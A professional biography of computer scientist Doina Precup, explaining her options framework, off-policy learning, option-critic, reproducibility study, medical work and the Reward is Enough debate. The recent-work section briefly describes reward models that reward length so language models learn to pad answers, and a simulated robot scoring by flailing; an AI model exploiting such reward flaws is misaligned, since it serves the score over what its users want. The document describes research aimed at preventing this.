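# Doina Precup: a professional biography

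## How did Precup get from Cluj-Napoca to a doctorate with Richard Sutton, and what did she contribute there?

Doina Precup is a Romanian-born computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. She teaches at McGill University in Montreal, heads Google DeepMind's Montreal office, and is a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, according to Mila's profile *Doina Precup*. She is best known for her doctoral research in the late 1990s, when she and two colleagues worked out how an agent can plan and learn with whole courses of action as well as single actions.

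### From Cluj-Napoca to Amherst

Science fiction drew Precup to the field. In 2017 she told RE-WORK, the producer of the Women in AI Podcast, that the robots in the books and films she liked were friendly and did nice things for people. Her grandmother taught mathematics, her mother was a university professor of computer science, and half the pupils at her computer science high school in Romania were girls. She noticed a gender gap in computer science only after she left Romania.

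Precup earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at the Technical University of Cluj-Napoca in 1994 and a master's there in 1995, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Doina Precup*. She then went on a Fulbright scholarship to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where she earned a second master's in 1997 and her doctorate in 2000.

Her supervisor was Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology before computer science and later shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with his UMass Amherst colleague Andrew Barto. Sutton was a senior research scientist in Amherst from 1995 to 1998 and then worked at AT&T Labs in Florham Park, New Jersey, until 2002, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*. He therefore arrived in the same year as Precup and left about two years before she finished. He remained adjunct faculty at the university after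 the move, according to the biographical note to his talk *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality with Reinforcement Learning*.

Their collaboration continued at a distance. When Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998) issued *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* as a technical report in April 1998, Sutton and Precup had Amherst addresses and Satinder Singh was in Colorado. By the time the journal version appeared in 1999, Sutton and Singh were at AT&T and Precup was still in Amherst.

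### Reinforcement learning, and the trouble with single steps

In a reinforcement learning problem, an agent observes the state of its environment at each discrete time step and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will pick each action in each state. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities and rewards that depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

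The agent tries to maximise the long-run total of its rewards, and usually counts later rewards for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the total that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots\}$$

Everything after the first reward in this sum is the value of the next state, discounted once. This relation, the Bellman equation, gives a practical way to compute values. A planner starts with a guess for every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the current guess for the next state. With enough repetition, the guesses settle on the right values. Learning methods such as Q-learning apply the same idea to the agent's own experience, without a model of the environment.

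The weakness is that each sweep carries information about value back by only one action. Suppose a state worth 10 lies five steps from the start of a corridor without rewards, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first sweep gives the neighbouring state a value of 9, the second gives the state behind it 8.1, and the fifth gives the start of the corridor about 5.9. A task that takes thousands of steps therefore needs many sweeps.

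People seem to plan at several levels of detail. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the journal version of the 1998 report, describes a traveller who decides first whether to go to a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift a telephone receiver. An ordinary MDP includes only the lowest of these levels. Planning and learning with courses of action that last many steps is called temporal abstraction, and Precup made it the subject of her dissertation, *Temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning* (2000).

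### What an option is

She, Sutton and Singh answered with the option, which has three parts, $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy $\pi$ chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. When it stops, the agent chooses another option. In an option for opening a door, $I$ contains the states with a door, $\pi$ covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and $\beta$ is 1 once the door is open.

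A single action also fits this definition, as an option that always stops after one step. The agent therefore chooses only among options, and existing algorithms carry over with few changes. Sutton and colleagues had earlier used "macro-actions" and "subcontrollers", among other terms, but switched to "options" because they wanted one name for both single actions and longer behaviors.

Suppose the agent starts option $o$ in state $s$, the option runs for $k$ steps, and afterwards the agent follows some policy $\mu$ for choosing further options. The value of starting $o$ is

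$$Q^{\mu}(s,o) = E\{r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} V^{\mu}(s_{t+k})\}$$

The terms up to $r_{t+k}$ are the rewards along the way. The last term is the value of the state where the option ends, discounted over $k$ steps. In the corridor, an option that covers all five steps earns no reward along the way and ends in a state worth 10, so its value is $0.9^5 \times 10$, or about 5.9. Computing this value took five sweeps with single actions but takes only one with the option.

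In most cases $k$ is random. If the walk takes five steps half the time and seven steps the other half, the value is the average of 5.90 and 4.78, about 5.34. For each state where the option might end, a planner can store one number that combines the chance of ending there with the discount for the delay, here about 0.534, instead of storing the possible durations separately. Precup and Sutton had called this a multi-time model in earlier papers from 1997 and 1998, and Precup was the first author of both.

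### Options and semi-Markov decision processes

A semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, is a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. It consists of states, actions, an expected discounted reward for each state-action pair, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time until arrival. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed set of options is an SMDP, provided the agent runs each option to its end.

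In the short proof, options take the place of actions. Once an option starts in a given state, the MDP's transition probabilities and the option's policy and stopping rule determine the distribution of how much reward comes in and where and when the option ends, regardless of what happened before it started. The theorem still holds if an option keeps a record of what has happened since it began, so that it can stop after a set time.

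This was useful because the existing theory of SMDPs, including its convergence proofs for planning and learning, now applied to options. Ronald Parr had proved a very similar result in his 1998 thesis at Berkeley, as Sutton and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that all their main results had precursors, and that their contribution was a simpler and more general setting for them.

### The four rooms

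The best-known example in the 1999 paper is a small grid divided into four rooms, with a hallway cell in each connecting wall. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise. Sutton and colleagues wrote two options by hand for each room, eight in all, each of which takes the agent from anywhere in the room to one of its two hallways. They also gave the planner an exact model of each option.

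They then put a goal worth 1 in one of the hallways and planned by repeated sweeps. With single actions, the region of correctly valued cells grew by one cell per sweep, and after two sweeps most of the grid still had its starting value of zero. With the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every cell in the rooms next to the goal, and the second did so for the whole grid. By then the planner had a complete and optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation, because each cell had two options with two possible outcomes each, rather than four actions with four outcomes each.

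Sutton and colleagues pointed out that a goal at a point where some of the options end is a favourable case, so they also tried a goal in the middle of a room. The hallway options alone can never solve that task, because they only lead to hallways. With options and single actions together, the values spread outward from the goal cell by cell during the first two sweeps. They then reached a hallway and began to spread room by room, and by the fourth sweep they were close to correct everywhere. By that time, single actions alone would have given non-zero values only to cells within three steps of the goal.

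In another test, the agent had no models and learned by Q-learning. It reached the goal much sooner when it had the hallway options, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent restricted to the hallway options did worse in the long run than one with single actions, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways.

These results show that good options speed up planning a lot when someone provides them. The planning experiments took the options and their models as given, so they offer little evidence about how hard it is to get them. Extra options also do not always help. Sutton and colleagues cited work by Milos Hauskrecht and others in which adding options could slow planning if the initial guesses were too optimistic.

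### Looking inside an option

SMDP theory treats each option as an indivisible unit. The agent starts it, waits, and sees where it ends up. But an option is also a policy in the underlying MDP, so its individual steps can be examined and changed. Sutton and colleagues thought the most interesting results came from doing this, and they gave three.

One is interruption. An agent that has worked out the values of its options can check at every step whether continuing the current one still looks at least as good as choosing again, and switch if it does not. Sutton and colleagues proved that this never lowers the value of any state and raises it wherever a switch might occur. In their example, an agent crosses a plane using seven landmarks and a controller that steers straight to each. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the best possible route in single actions took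 425. With interruption, the agent cut the corners and took 474 steps, closing most of the gap with one comparison per step.

An agent can also learn about an option from fragments of experience. Whenever it takes the action that an option would have taken, it can update its estimate for that option, even if the option isn't running, so it can learn about many options at once. In the four rooms, an agent that moved at random and never selected a hallway option still learned the values of the hallway options. Sutton and colleagues proved that the method converges for options with deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

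Finally, the agent can learn the policy inside an option. The designer assigns a value to each state where the option ends, such as 1 for the target hallway and 0 for every other state outside the room, and ordinary Q-learning learns a policy that reaches the hallway. Sutton and colleagues recovered all eight hallway options this way from random behaviour.

In the 1999 paper, subgoals such as reaching a hallway are given in advance, and the conclusion lists their source among the matters that "remain incompletely understood". The choice of subgoals is obvious to a person in a four-room grid but may not be in a large problem, and the framework's practical value depends heavily on it. Other researchers soon proposed ways to find subgoals. A UMass Amherst lecture lists several, including looking for states that the agent visits often only on successful runs, and for states that lie between densely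 connected regions, as a doorway does. Nearly two decades later, in *Constructing Temporal Abstractions Autonomously in Reinforcement Learning*, Bacon and Precup (2018) still described learning such abstractions without human input as "quite daunting"; their own approach was an architecture called option-critic.

In 2019 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ) gave the 1999 paper its Classic Paper Award. According to the award citation, researchers still formulate the problem in the paper's terms. The prize is for papers at least 15 years old, according to McGill University's *Prof. Precup receives 2019 Classic AIJ Paper Award* (2019). On her home page, *Doina Precup*, she describes it as her paper introducing the options framework. Sutton was the first author, but the multi-time models on which the paper was based came from papers Precup had led.

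### Learning about one policy while following another

Learning about an option that is not running is a case of a wider problem, off-policy learning. The agent behaves according to one policy, the behaviour policy, and wants to know the value of another, the target policy. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, took up the problem in its plainest form, with both policies fixed. (Eligibility traces are a form of bookkeeping that lets one new reward correct the estimates for many earlier steps.)

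The difficulty is that the data come from the wrong distribution. Statisticians have a standard remedy, importance sampling, which weights each sample by how much likelier it is under the distribution of interest than under the one that produced it. For an episode of reinforcement learning, the weight is a product over the agent's choices:

$$w = \prod_i \frac{\pi(s_i,a_i)}{b(s_i,a_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the target policy and $b$ is the behaviour policy. If the target policy picks an action 80% of the time and the behaviour policy picks it 20% of the time, each occurrence of that action multiplies the weight by 4. Ten in a row give a weight of about a million. Such episodes are very rare, but each one dominates the average when it occurs, so the plain method is correct in the long run but very noisy until then.

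Precup and colleagues offered several improvements. One weights each reward only by the choices made before it, since later choices cannot have affected it. They proved that this "per-decision" version still gives the right answer on average. Another, tree backup, drops the ratios. At each step it combines the new estimate for the action the agent took with the old estimates for the other actions, weighting each by the target policy's probability of choosing that action. It therefore works even when the behaviour policy is unknown, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair.

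Precup and her colleagues compared the methods on 100 randomly generated MDPs of 100 states each, for up to 1,000 episodes. Plain importance sampling was slow and erratic. Tree backup was the most accurate in the medium and long term, and only weighted importance sampling did slightly better when there were few episodes. The tests and proofs covered small problems in which the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state and action and updates it at the end of an episode. They also cited preliminary results from her dissertation, in which tree backup sped up learning about options, or extended actions, compared with one-step methods.

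Later researchers remember the paper mostly for importance sampling. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) credits it with bringing the technique into off-policy reinforcement learning. That is slightly generous, since Precup and her colleagues cited a weighted version that Sutton and Barto had described briefly in their 1998 textbook. The 2000 paper added the per-decision and tree-backup methods, and what appeared to be the first convergence proofs for off-policy learning over more than one step.

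## What has she built at McGill and Mila since 2000?

Precup moved to Montreal in the year she finished her doctorate. She joined McGill's School of Computer Science as an assistant professor in July 2000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and later became an associate professor. From 2015 to 2017 she was also associate dean of research in the Faculty of Science. RE-WORK also credits her with a Tier I Canada Research Chair in machine learning, a federally funded post for senior researchers. By 2018 she was associate scientific director of Healthy Brains for Healthy Lives, a McGill neuroscience programme, and already led DeepMind's Montreal team.

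### The Reasoning and Learning Lab

Her research group at McGill, the Reasoning and Learning Lab, dates from 2001. According to its website, the lab has eight co-directors, including Precup, Joelle Pineau and Prakash Panangaden, and studies probabilistic systems, from Markov processes and reinforcement learning to natural language processing.

Pineau came to machine learning from speech recognition and robotics. In 2018 she headed Facebook's AI research site in Montreal while Precup headed DeepMind's, and both kept their McGill posts. Pineau later led Meta's Fundamental AI Research team until May 2025, according to University Affairs' *Former Facebook VP champions Canadian digital sovereignty*, and now works at both McGill and the AI company Cohere.

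The lab's site also has a list of Precup's students, last updated in about 2023. It showed 33 doctoral students at the time, a very large group for one professor, even with co-supervisors. Among those who had left, Khimya Khetarpal (PhD 2022) was a research scientist at DeepMind, Emmanuel Bengio (PhD 2022) was a senior machine learning scientist at the drug discovery company Recursion, and Bogdan Mazoure (PhD 2023) was at Apple. Vincent François-Lavet, a postdoctoral researcher until 2020, was an assistant professor at VU Amsterdam. Some of them have probably moved since.

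Precup wrote the lab's best-known paper on options with two other students, Pierre-Luc Bacon and Jean Harb. Harb finished a master's thesis on options at McGill in 2016 and was still on the list as a doctoral student. Bacon is now at the Université de Montréal, where he holds the same kind of research chair as Precup, according to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

### Mila membership and the CIFAR chair

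Mila began in 1993 as Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the Université de Montréal. In 2017 it became a partnership between that university and McGill, together with Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. Mila does not award degrees, so a student who works with Precup enrols at a university and gets access to Mila through her.

Precup is a Core Academic Member of Mila. According to Mila's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the type of membership determines how much Mila expects a professor to contribute and what the professor's students get. Students of core members have a desk in Mila's academic space and can use its computing infrastructure. Students of associate members get a shared desk and most of the digital tools but can't use the computing infrastructure, which is the most important difference for a group that trains neural networks.

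She is also a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The federal government set up these chairs in 2017, as part of its national AI strategy, to recruit leading researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Precup was in the first cohort of 29. Mila nominated the six from McGill, and an international committee reviewed them, according to McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs*. The committee had members from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook, and some of these companies also employed people in the cohort.

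Precup became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2018 and was renewed in 2023, according to her CIFAR profile. Each chair comes with five years of dedicated research funding (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*), so her current term should run to 2028. The programme's ten-year funding cycle ends in 2031, according to The Logic.

CIFAR does not give the value of her chair, but chairs in the latest round averaged about 570,000 dollars. Davidson (2026), in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*, reports that 24 million dollars went to 42 new and renewed chairs. According to Mila, doctoral students usually receive 25,000 to 31,000 dollars a year, mostly from their supervisor's research funds, so an average chair would cover stipends for about four doctoral students for five years.

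### Option-critic: learning options from reward alone

Most work on finding options automatically looked for subgoals first and then trained a policy to reach each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, objected that this scales badly and that learning these policies can take as much work as solving the whole task. In their method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2017, the designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns everything else from the reward for the task.

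Each option $o$ has a policy $\pi_o$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and a stopping probability $\beta_o$ with parameters $\phi$. In the deep-learning version, a neural network outputs both. The agent improves them by gradient ascent. It works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected total reward, then takes a small step in the direction that raises it.

To do this, it needs to know what it is worth to arrive in a state $s'$ with option $o$ still running:

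$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

The option continues with probability $1-\beta_o(s')$, and the agent gets the value of continuing, $Q(s',o)$. Otherwise the option stops, and the agent gets $V(s')$, the value of choosing again. The value of taking action $a$ while the option runs, $Q_U(s,o,a)$, is the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $U$ in the next state.

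Bacon and colleagues proved two theorems that give the gradients. In their algorithm, they lead to these updates after each step, with learning rates $\alpha_\theta$ and $\alpha_\phi$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta \frac{\partial \log \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a)$$

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha_\phi \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \phi}\,\bigl(Q(s',o) - V(s')\bigr)$$

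The first makes an action more likely the more it is worth to the whole task, whereas an option trained on a subgoal learns only to reach that subgoal. The second compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth 4 and choosing again is worth 5, the bracket is −1 and the update raises the probability of stopping in that state. This is a gradual, learned version of the interruption rule from the 1999 options paper. The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses what to do and a critic estimates how good those choices are. Here the critic learns faster than the options change.

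Bacon and colleagues first tried the method in the four rooms. The goal stayed in one doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in the lower right room. Over 350 runs, the option-critic agent recovered faster on average than two agents that used only single actions, after learning the original task about as fast. With four or eight options, it tended to end them near the doorways, whereas in 1999 the designers had put in knowledge of the doorways by hand.

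In Pinball, where the agent steers a ball through a maze of obstacles, option-critic had a nearly optimal set of options after 40 episodes. Precup and her colleagues then gave it eight options and a deep network and trained it on four Atari games. It beat the original DQN, the DeepMind system that had learned such games from the screen in 2013, on Asterisk, Seaquest and Zaxxon, but not on Ms. Pacman. When it had only two options in Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down. These options are easy to interpret, but they are much simpler than the "fly or drive" level of planning that motivated options.

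Options also tend to shrink until they last a single step, a known weakness of the method. If the agent always picks the option it rates highest, $V(s')$ in the second update is the largest of the option values, so the bracket can never be positive. The update can therefore raise the stopping probability but never lower it. The reward does not favor longer options either, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. Bacon and colleagues added a margin of 0.01 to the bracket, so an option worth 0.004 less than the best one gets +0.006 and the update makes it last longer. All four Atari agents trained with this margin, so their results do not show that lasting options emerge from reward alone.

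Options can also fail in the opposite way, which the objective does not penalise either. One option with a flexible enough policy can solve the whole task by itself, so it never needs to stop and the others are never used.

The lab kept working on the problem. *The Termination Critic* (2019) cites a 2018 paper by Harb, Bacon, Martin Klissarov and Precup on learning options with a "deliberation cost", a penalty for switching options. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Anna Harutyunyan and others separated the stopping rule the agent follows from the one it learns about, so that it could learn short options from the experience of longer ones. Bacon and colleagues had named a different limitation of their work as perhaps the biggest. They assumed that every option can start anywhere, so the agent never learns an initiation set.

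Researchers still use the architecture. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), for example, applies it to robot navigation. According to CIFAR's profile of Precup, her students won two Outstanding Student Paper Awards in 2017, the year of the AAAI presentation, but the profile does not include the papers' titles.

### How much of a result is luck?

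Deep reinforcement learning combines reinforcement learning with neural networks, and researchers usually present their results as learning curves like those for the Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam et al., 2017), Precup and five co-authors from McGill and Microsoft Maluuba examined how far these curves can be trusted. They tested four standard algorithms on simulated robots and varied details that published papers often left out.

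One of these was the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator and so determines, for example, the network's initial weights. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the TRPO algorithm, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A researcher could therefore have reported a difference caused by the seeds as an improvement in the algorithm.

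The test shows that this can happen but not how often. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, some of which will look much worse than others, and Henderson and colleagues do not explain how they chose their split. But five runs was a high number at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement learning papers they reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own paper.

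In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and others found that comparing the averages of five runs per game on one Atari benchmark makes a meaningless change look like an improvement about half the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Several widely cited improvements on that benchmark vanished or reversed when the researchers accounted for the uncertainty.

The choice of implementation affected results as much as luck did. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same main settings on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training, over five runs.

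| TRPO code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors' code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The OpenAI version was the best of the three on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. These averages also come from five runs each, but the HalfCheetah gap between the original code and OpenAI's is about six times its standard error. A researcher could therefore have made a new method look better on HalfCheetah by using OpenAI's version as the baseline.

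Network size also affected the scores. PPO, a close relative of TRPO, scored 2,790 on Hopper with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. The ranking of algorithms depended on the task. The algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against about 1,250 for TRPO, but on Hopper TRPO scored higher, with 2,965 against 1,632.

A high score did not always mean that the robot had learned the task. In Swimmer, a robot could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended showing videos of the behaviour as well as the scores. They also asked researchers to report every setting, publish their code, run many seeds and test differences for significance. They did not specify how many runs to do, because the right number depends on how much the algorithm's results vary.

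Their experiments covered only one family of algorithms on a handful of simulated robots, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the paper for its advice not to treat a lucky result from one random seed as evidence.

### Medical research

Precup has long worked on medical applications as well. She co-authored BRATS, a widely used 2014 benchmark for finding brain tumours in medical images. A more recent project predicts whether intrauterine insemination, a common first treatment for infertility, will lead to pregnancy. The treatment's success rate is fairly low, so a reliable prediction could help couples and doctors decide whether to go on with it.

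The data came from one clinic, where 3,535 couples went through 9,501 treatment cycles between January 2011 and December 2015, according to the abstract on Mila's *Portrait of Doina Precup*. Precup and her co-authors trained several kinds of model on 21 clinical and laboratory measurements per cycle. A linear support vector machine, which adds up the measurements with learned weights and uses the total to separate likely successes from likely failures, performed best, ahead of more complex methods such as random forests.

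The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.78. Given one cycle that led to a positive pregnancy test and one that did not, it ranks the successful cycle higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The strongest predictors included sperm concentration, the drugs used to stimulate the ovaries, cycle length and the woman's age. The man's age was the weakest predictor.

That is useful but far from certain for an individual couple. The study also used old records from a single centre, and Precup and her co-authors want the model tested on independent data before any clinic uses it.

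### Recent work

Many of the latest papers listed on Precup's Mila profile are about language models. One concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during fine-tuning so that it learns to produce answers that score well. A reward model can pick up the wrong cues. For example, if the better answers in its training data are usually longer, it may reward length itself, and the language model then learns to pad its answers.

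Precup and her co-authors built a training method called CROME to prevent this. It trains the reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. In one kind, the answers differ in a single quality that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model has to prefer the better one. In the other, they differ only in something superficial, such as length or format, and the reward model has to rate them equally. A language model identifies the qualities that matter, so nobody needs to list the misleading cues in advance, but the method depends on it picking the right qualities. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, CROME improved on earlier methods by 5.4% on average, 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

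In another paper, Precup and her co-authors studied how to combine models fine-tuned for different tasks. LoRA, the usual method for efficient fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They instead trained a small subset of the original weights and merged the results for up to 20 language tasks. The merged model did better on those tasks than one merged from LoRA add-ons or from fully fine-tuned models. All the methods still performed poorly on tasks outside the training set.

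She has also kept working on the structure of long tasks. Other researchers have used Laplacian representations, which describe each state by how it connects to others, to discover options. In a recent study, Precup and her co-authors used these representations directly as inputs to Q-learning on 23 Atari games, where they substantially improved learning. She and others have also written an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the wider field that includes options. They survey ways of discovering task structure, from an agent's own experience to the use of language models, and write that it is still unclear how to define good structure or on which problems finding it would help.

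## How did she come to lead DeepMind Montreal, and what has she worked on there?

DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, became famous in 2016 when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On 6 October 2017 its co-founder Demis Hassabis announced in *Strengthening our commitment to Canadian research* (2017) that the company would open a second Canadian office, in Montreal, with Precup as its head. Three months earlier DeepMind had announced its first laboratory outside the UK, in Edmonton, where Precup's doctoral supervisor Richard Sutton was on the research team.

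Shibl Mourad took charge of engineering and programme management at both Canadian offices. As part of its collaboration with McGill, DeepMind planned to fund AI research and sponsor PhD students, though Hassabis gave no amounts. Precup kept her professorship and continued to lecture and supervise students.

Precup said in McGill University's *Q&A with Doina Precup* that she had known DeepMind since it was a very small startup. People from the company came to one of the workshops she and her colleagues organised at the Bellairs Institute, McGill's research station in Barbados. She followed their research afterwards and visited them once, and several graduates of her lab went to work there. She told RE•WORK that at DeepMind she did mainly fundamental research on reinforcement learning, while her applied projects, such as clinical monitoring and the analysis of cell phone recordings, stayed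 at McGill.

### Foreign companies and Canadian talent

McGill's interviewer asked her about the common worry that Canada needs to develop its own AI companies and not just attract foreign ones. Canadian taxpayers help pay to train AI researchers. If a foreign company hires them, much of the profit and the control over their work may go abroad, and local startups have to compete for staff with a far richer employer.

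Precup answered that Canada should try to have both. She said that researchers who would otherwise have left would now stay, and that some would found companies. She compared this to Silicon Valley, where computer scientists settle because they have many employers to choose from. She also expected her students to intern at DeepMind and then come back, and some DeepMind staff to teach at McGill. A few researchers from Google Brain's Montreal group had just become adjunct professors there.

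She had just taken a job with one of these companies, so she was not a neutral judge. Her answer is also more convincing about whether researchers stay in Montreal than about who profits from their work. Her former students' careers offer mixed evidence, since Pierre-Luc Bacon became a professor in Montreal while three others joined foreign-owned companies. But people can work for a foreign company without leaving Montreal, and four careers can't show how many researchers would have left without the new office.

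### Reward is Enough

Precup's most disputed paper from her DeepMind years is *Reward is Enough* (2021), which she wrote with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Sutton about how intelligence arises. McGill University lecture slides from 2025, also titled *Reward is Enough*, describe the paper as a thought experiment and give its argument in steps.

Intelligence consists of many abilities, such as perceiving, remembering, planning and communicating. AI researchers have usually given each ability its own goal. For example, they train vision systems to recognise objects and language systems to parse sentences or predict the next word. This has led to great progress on each ability, but researchers have found it hard to combine them.

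Silver, Precup and their co-authors proposed to start from a single goal. This might be minimising hunger for an animal, winning games for a Go program, or keeping things clean for a kitchen robot, and a reward can represent each of these. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to collect much reward. To find the keys in its pocket, it has to combine movement with perception. If turning its head takes time, it has to learn when looking is worth the time. An agent that keeps improving at maximising its reward should therefore pick up such abilities. They hypothesised that all the abilities of intelligence can be understood as means to more reward, and that this may hold for many simple rewards in many environments.

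AlphaGo is their main example. Earlier researchers had treated the recognition of good shapes, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo had one goal, to win as many games as possible, and became good at all three. This is evidence for their view, but it comes from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

The slides also list problems with the alternatives. Supervised learning ties an agent to its teacher's goals, unsupervised learning gives it no basis for choosing actions, and any dataset is much smaller than the world. Next-word prediction has brought major advances in language, but may not lead to purposeful conversation. According to the slides, most environments in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough, and maximising reward efficiently is still a challenge. "Enough" therefore refers to what is possible in principle, and the slides give no estimate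 of how long it would take.

### The critics

Herbert Roitblat called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), he objected that Silver and his co-authors offered no specific evidence and only repeated that known solutions are consistent with reward maximisation. His objection has some merit, because almost any behaviour can be made to maximise a reward by rewarding the agent for doing exactly that. The hypothesis has content only if it is limited to *simple* rewards, and the paper provides no test of how simple they have to be.

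Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) made a more technical objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accepted that an agent could acquire knowledge or learn to imitate by maximising reward, but denied that the reward could always be a single number. Intelligent agents usually have several conflicting goals. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals, but a weighted sum can miss good compromises.

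Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If speed has weight $w$ and safety $1-w$, the balanced route always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. No choice of $w$ makes the robot take the balanced route, although many people would prefer it.

A defender could reward the robot with the lower of its two scores. This is still a single number, and it is higher for the balanced route. But it depends on the totals for the whole trip, so it is not a simple sum of rewards for each step. The objection is therefore stronger against weighted sums than against single numbers in general.

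Vamplew and colleagues also argued from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Animals need to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours, so they concluded that no single signal could combine the two. This argument is less convincing, because a single reward can depend on the state of the body and give pain more weight when it is severe.

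Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that has learned only about a combined reward has little basis for adapting if priorities change, whereas one that has learned about each component can adapt almost at once. They also thought that building a general AI around a single number would greatly increase the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour, even if it worked.

### Tasks that no reward can express

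In the same year, Precup and six co-authors worked on a related question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021). They studied the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single reward. They imagined a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants and has to convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The rewards have to be Markov, as in any MDP, so they cannot depend on what happened earlier.

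Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each kind of definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

A simple version of one of their examples shows why. Bob goes back and forth between a left room and a right room, whatever he does, and in each room he presses either a red or a blue button. Alice wants him to use one colour in the left room and the other in the right, but doesn't mind which is which. Let $L_r$ and $L_b$ be the total discounted reward that Bob collects in the left room if he always presses red or blue there, and let $R_r$ and $R_b$ be the same for the right room. Then

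$$(L_r + R_b) + (L_b + R_r) = (L_r + R_r) + (L_b + R_b)$$

The left side is the combined value of the two policies Alice accepts, and the right side is that of the two she rejects. Since the sides are equal, Alice cannot make both acceptable policies better than both of the others. If she makes the acceptable ones optimal, the other two become optimal as well.

Alice cares about a combination of presses, but a Markov reward attaches to each press separately. If the reward could depend on Bob's previous press, she could reward him for changing colour. She could also use two rewards, one for red presses and one for blue, and require a minimum of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) contains a general result of this kind, that rewards with several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For such tasks, Vamplew and his co-authors were right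 that a reward with several numbers can express more than a reward with one.

In a less interesting counterexample, Alice wants Bob to take a certain action in a state he never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that no Markov reward can rank one policy above another if they differ only in such a state.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the policies in a set differed more. The experiment shows that the problem is not confined to contrived cases, but it doesn't show how often the problem would come up in practice, because random sets probably don't look much like the tasks people care about.

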